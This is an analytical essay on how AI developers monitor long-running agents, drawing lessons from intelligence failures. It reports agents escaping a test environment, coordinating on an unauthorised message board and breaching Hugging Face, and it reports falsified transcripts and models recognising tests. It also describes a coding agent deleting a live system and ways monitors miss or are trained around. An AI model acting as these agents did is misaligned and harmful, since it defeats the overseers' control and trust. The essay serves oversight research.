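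A review after the session can explain damage but not prevent it. In October OpenAI described a system meant to let staff step in before an incident grows. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automatic layers. The lowest is a set of activation probes, small programs that look for warning patterns in the numbers inside a model while it works. The next three are a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an AI agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People then respond to the cases that remain. Probes need much less computing power than investigations, so each layer presumably passes on only a small share of what it checks.

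Agents that work for hours or days need a check on their whole sequence of steps, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor the company built to follow the entire session. The monitor can pause the agent and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm was false. That leaves the decision with someone who wants the task finished. Britain's SIS weakened its checks on human sources in a similar way when it put the checkers under the managers who ran those sources. A colleague with no stake in the task would be a better judge of a serious alarm.

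OpenAI also tries to limit what an agent can do if nobody notices it in time. It now trains its most capable models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The automatic stop may be more useful at night, because stopping a model within 35 seconds of an order makes little difference if nobody reads the alarm until morning.

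*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Anthropic used to look inside Claude Opus 4.6 during an audit before its release. One copy of the model turns Claude's internal numbers into a written description, and a second copy reconstructs the numbers from that description alone. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must have kept much of the information. The audit found signs that Claude sometimes recognised it was being tested without saying so, which a monitor reading only its written reasoning could have missed. However, auditing one model before release is a much smaller job than monitoring every agent continuously.

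### A monitor that was not running

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it had disabled certain safeguards so that the tests would show what the models could do, and that the agents were trying to solve the test. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) recounts that about 1,200 agents had been using an unauthorised message board and around 700 took part in the attack.

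OpenAI concluded that its current monitor, had it been running, would have alerted the security team "more than a day before" the breach. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes this conclusion and points out that nobody had used the monitoring, so it had not failed. Israel's listening devices were also off in 1973. Their silence reassured Israel's leaders, but there is no public sign that a monitor's silence reassured anyone at OpenAI.

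The company has an interest in believing that its monitor would have worked. But the agents' sessions still exist, so outsiders could check by running the monitor on them. Nobody could do a comparable check for the Israeli devices.

Rein and Kaufman spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal agent monitoring as it stood on 21 July and found several weaknesses (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

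### How much people can read

Take an imaginary developer whose agents perform one million actions a day, of which its monitor flags 1 percent. If a person needs five minutes to check each flag, checking them all takes

10,000 × 5 / 60 ≈ 833 hours

or a day's work for 104 people on eight-hour shifts. Ten reviewers can read 960 flags, which is under a tenth. The rest would go unread, like many of the satellite images of 1998.

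A second AI can sort the flags so that people read the most worrying ones. If 20 of the million actions are serious and the monitor flags 18 of them, ten reviewers picking flags at random would find about two. If the second AI puts 90 percent of the serious flags near the top, the same reviewers would find about 16. Without it, the developer would need 94 reviewers to find as many.

However, the reviewers no longer see a fair sample of what the monitor flags. If the second AI always ranks one kind of dangerous action as routine, the reviewers will never see that kind. If the monitor flags one such action a day, as assumed in the table, reviewers picking at random would probably have come across one within weeks.

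| How the developer chooses 960 flags a day | Serious actions found, of the day's 20 | Chance of seeing the wrongly ranked kind within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| At random | about 2 | 95% |
| The second AI chooses all of them | about 16 | 0% |
| The second AI chooses 864, and 96 are random picks from the rest | about 16 | 27% |

The third method seems well worth using. It moves one reviewer in ten away from the highest-ranked items, and within three months the chance of seeing the kind of item that was wrongly ranked rises to 61 percent.

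A random sample of the actions that the monitor didn't flag will almost certainly miss the two serious ones, just as a random sample of the intercepts that a filter discards would miss the few important ones. To find out how often a monitor misses serious actions, a developer has to test it on cases where the developer already knows the right answer.

OpenAI's own figures suggest that sorting by AI can leave people with very little to read. According to IT Brief UK, the company had monitored tens of millions of sessions in five months and sent people about 1,000 moderate alerts. One person could handle that many, roughly seven a day. But people saw at most about one session in 20,000 because of such an alert, and software judged nearly all the others harmless. We can't tell from the small number of alerts alone whether the agents behaved well or the monitor missed a lot.

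Investigators of the Hugging Face breach also had too much to read. They came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If the average were one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all.

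METR therefore had AI read them, at a cost of roughly $400,000, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). The investigators were unsure whether their AI's account of the other AI was true, and METR's report describes the agents METR used as "often unreliable". Readers of the report are also relying partly on AI-written summaries of what the other AI did.

### Proving that the monitor works

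The Israeli case suggests checking regularly that the monitor is on, which takes little effort. The imaginary developer could plant a harmless fake violation every hour and have software check that the alarm arrived. If ten of these alarms a day also went to reviewers, handling them would take 50 minutes in total, or about 1 percent of the ten reviewers' time.

Planted alarms work only where someone remembers to plant them. A developer should therefore also compare the number of actions its computers carried out with the number the monitor read. If the computers carried out a million and the monitor read 940,000, someone other than the person who runs the monitor should explain the other 60,000. When Elazar asked about the listening devices, he asked the man who had kept them off. These checks would probably catch a gap like the one in July within hours, but they would not show how accurate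 the monitor is on the actions it reads.

A developer has to validate an AI monitor, as an agency should validate a human source. The DIA distributed Curveball's claims without finding out whether he had worked in a weapons factory. The developer similarly has to check whether the monitor receives the whole session and how often it catches known violations.

In 2026, OpenAI tested new safeguards on a long-running model after pausing staff access to it because the model had taken unwanted actions. Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a small set of those situations with the safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. The company notes that the model did not always misbehave the same way the second time.

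A small set proves less than it seems to. If a monitor catches every serious violation in *n* independent tests, the highest miss rate *m* that still fits the result, at the usual 95 percent confidence, comes from

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05

A monitor that passes all 20 of 20 tests could still be missing 14 percent of serious violations. Lowering that to 1 percent takes about 300 tests. Collecting that many realistic tests would be most of the work, but every new incident adds some, and the developer can reuse them whenever it changes the monitor. This practice probably gives the most benefit for the effort of all those that the historical cases suggest.

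The records need checking too. According to Henry, METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed more skillful ones. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping logs where the agents can't change them and by comparing an agent's account with separate records of what the computers did.

Old cases also go out of date. India changed the signs that American satellites were looking for, and training could unintentionally change the signs that a monitor looks for in an AI model. If a developer penalises a model every time the monitor flags it, the number of flags may fall because the model has learned to behave better, or because it has learned to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't flag. OpenAI treats this as a separate problem and also tests its monitors on simulated attacks. A developer can protect itself further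 by keeping some monitors out of training and using them only to check the results.

### Readers, outsiders and dissent

The history of satellite photography suggests that an organisation should hire more readers whenever it collects more, but this is only partly right for the imaginary developer. Reading every flag seven days a week would take about 146 people on five-day weeks, compared with 14 for the ten-reviewer version. At an assumed $150,000 each, the extra staff would cost almost $20 million a year. They would find about two more serious actions a day than reviewing the sorted pile would, at roughly $30,000 each. That would be cheap if the extra finds prevented another Hugging Face breach but expensive if most of them were minor.

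A smaller increase spent on random samples, night shifts and proper investigations would probably do more good. The budget for these should grow with the number of agents, because ten reviewers who can barely keep up this year will fall behind if the agents' work doubles.

An independent channel guards against mistakes that the main system repeats every day. It could consist of staff who report odd behaviour, customers who complain, or outside organisations that watch for trouble. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) argue for an international monitoring body that is independent of AI developers and has steady funding from outside the industry. They interviewed 14 specialists and identified 12 kinds of evidence it could look for, including conversations users have published and unusual traffic to the companies that run large models.

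They concede that public information cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because much of the best evidence is in companies' private logs. They also have not tested their methods on a confirmed case. An outside body would therefore be a poor replacement for a developer's own monitor, but it would be more useful for noticing when a developer's reassuring reports don't match what customers are seeing. A few analysts could start this work without anyone's permission.

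Warnings also need a way to reach someone who can act. According to Jackson and Ford, an internal OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, weeks before the breach. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. In Israel, Sergeant V's superiors answered her warnings, but they were the people whose judgment she was questioning.

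A developer could let any employee send a concern to someone outside their team who has the power to pause a system and must reply in writing. The power to pause may matter more than the written reply. If staff sent 150 concerns a month and each took an hour to answer, the developer would need about one full-time person to answer them. The benefit is hard to predict, because Israel had a procedure for dissent before 2023 and it did little good.

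OpenAI plans to centralise its response to incidents. That should help someone connect several weak signs, which nobody did on the night before the Hamas attack. But it could also give one office the kind of control over warnings that Israel's Military Intelligence had in 1973, so staff would still need a way to raise warnings without going through that office.

Reviewers also need to maintain their skills. The experiments on skill loss give mixed results, but a reviewer who sees only flagged sessions may forget what ordinary ones look like, and then can't tell whether the monitor's standard for normal behaviour is sensible. The random samples would help at no extra cost. Mitchell and colleagues add that programmers who supervise coding agents sometimes treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Reviewers could practise on old sessions in which the plan and the actions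 differed. Such training is cheap, though nobody seems to have shown how much it improves monitoring.

### Where the comparison breaks

A developer using AI monitors has some large advantages over an intelligence agency. The developer can run a new monitor on last month's sessions, whereas Israel could not rerun October 1973 with its listening devices switched on. The developer can also halt an agent, cut its internet connection or withdraw the model, which is far more control than the CIA had over the crowds in Tehran.

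A developer can search the numbers inside a model for signs of what it is going to do. No agency could examine Sadat or Saddam Hussein this way. But the methods are still young. According to Henry, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the insides of models, wrote in December 2025 that most techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they did not directly train their tool to give true explanations, and they checked its findings by other methods.

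The agents are also mostly unlike the enemies in the older cases. Hamas wanted to kill Israelis, while the agents in July were apparently trying to pass a test. Bollinger and colleagues describe an Amazon coding agent that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025 and decided to delete and rebuild a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. An agent that isn't trying to hide should be easier to catch, but if it does damage in minutes, a monitor has far less time to warn anyone than the intelligence agencies had.

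A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real work, so good results can mislead. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the limits of fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. A developer that uses all three is more likely to notice when one of them gives misleading results.

In other ways an AI monitor is worse than a satellite. An analyst had to interpret the photographs of Pokhran herself, and she could look at them again after the tests to see what she had missed. An AI monitor usually gives a verdict, and a reviewer who receives "no concern" has little reason to open the session. Developers could require the monitor to cite the exact actions behind each verdict, so that a person can check a few of them quickly.

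A monitor may also share faults with the agents it watches, especially if both come from the same company or the same underlying model. Anthropic's audit tool starts as two copies of the model under examination. Imagine two monitors that each miss 10 percent of serious actions. The share that both miss is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses)

Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of problems. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 1 percent. If the second monitor misses half of whatever the first misses, both will miss 5 percent, and adding a third monitor of the same kind might achieve very little. Similarly, in 2002 several human sources appeared to confirm each other's reports that Iraq had mobile biological weapons factories, but all of them were wrong.

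A developer can measure this overlap by running both monitors on the same known cases. It could then choose a second monitor that makes different mistakes from the first, even if it is somewhat weaker overall.

### The case against relying on human oversight

Most of these practices assume that people can judge what a monitor shows them. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, doubts this. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and found that people largely cannot provide the oversight the policies require. He also thinks such policies can do harm, because officials may adopt a faulty system assuming that somebody will catch its mistakes. He would require an agency to show that its oversight works before it uses a system.

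More recent work gives him some support. Mitchell and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires overseers to watch for automation bias in themselves, and that such rules rarely address whether people can comply. Margondai and colleagues conclude from experiments that simply pairing a person with an AI often produces worse results than the better of the two alone. Many of those experiments used much simpler systems than today's agents, but the concern has probably grown since, because a person is more likely to spoil a good decision when the AI is usually right.

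Davidovic (2026) makes a related argument in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* about military AI agents that combine battlefield information. In one of her examples, a drone feed shows four vehicles, a patrol reports a small convoy, and an intercept suggests a larger number of trucks. An agent could decide what this discrepancy means before any commander sees it. The commander still gives the order, but it is based on the agent's earlier choices about where to look and what to believe. She concludes that human judgment has little effect in those parts of the process.

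Davidovic does not conclude from this that human judgment is unnecessary. She thinks militaries cannot justify using such agents in lethal operations, although she considers an outright ban unrealistic. She also accepts that it is unclear how far armed forces have adopted them. Her argument applies less strongly to a software company, which can often undo an agent's mistake, but it applies fully to actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing secret data. Developers could bar agents from taking those actions unsupervised.

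Green's objection applies most strongly to people who approve actions one at a time, and the review-capacity example suggests that hardly anyone will do that. Ten reviewers who read 960 of a million actions are not overseeing the agents in any ordinary sense, but they can oversee the monitor by testing it on known cases, sampling what it dismisses and deciding which agents should not run at all. They can spend days on this work and measure how well they do it, which would produce something close to the evidence Green would demand. A developer that tells the public it keeps "a human in the loop" should say which of these jobs the human does.
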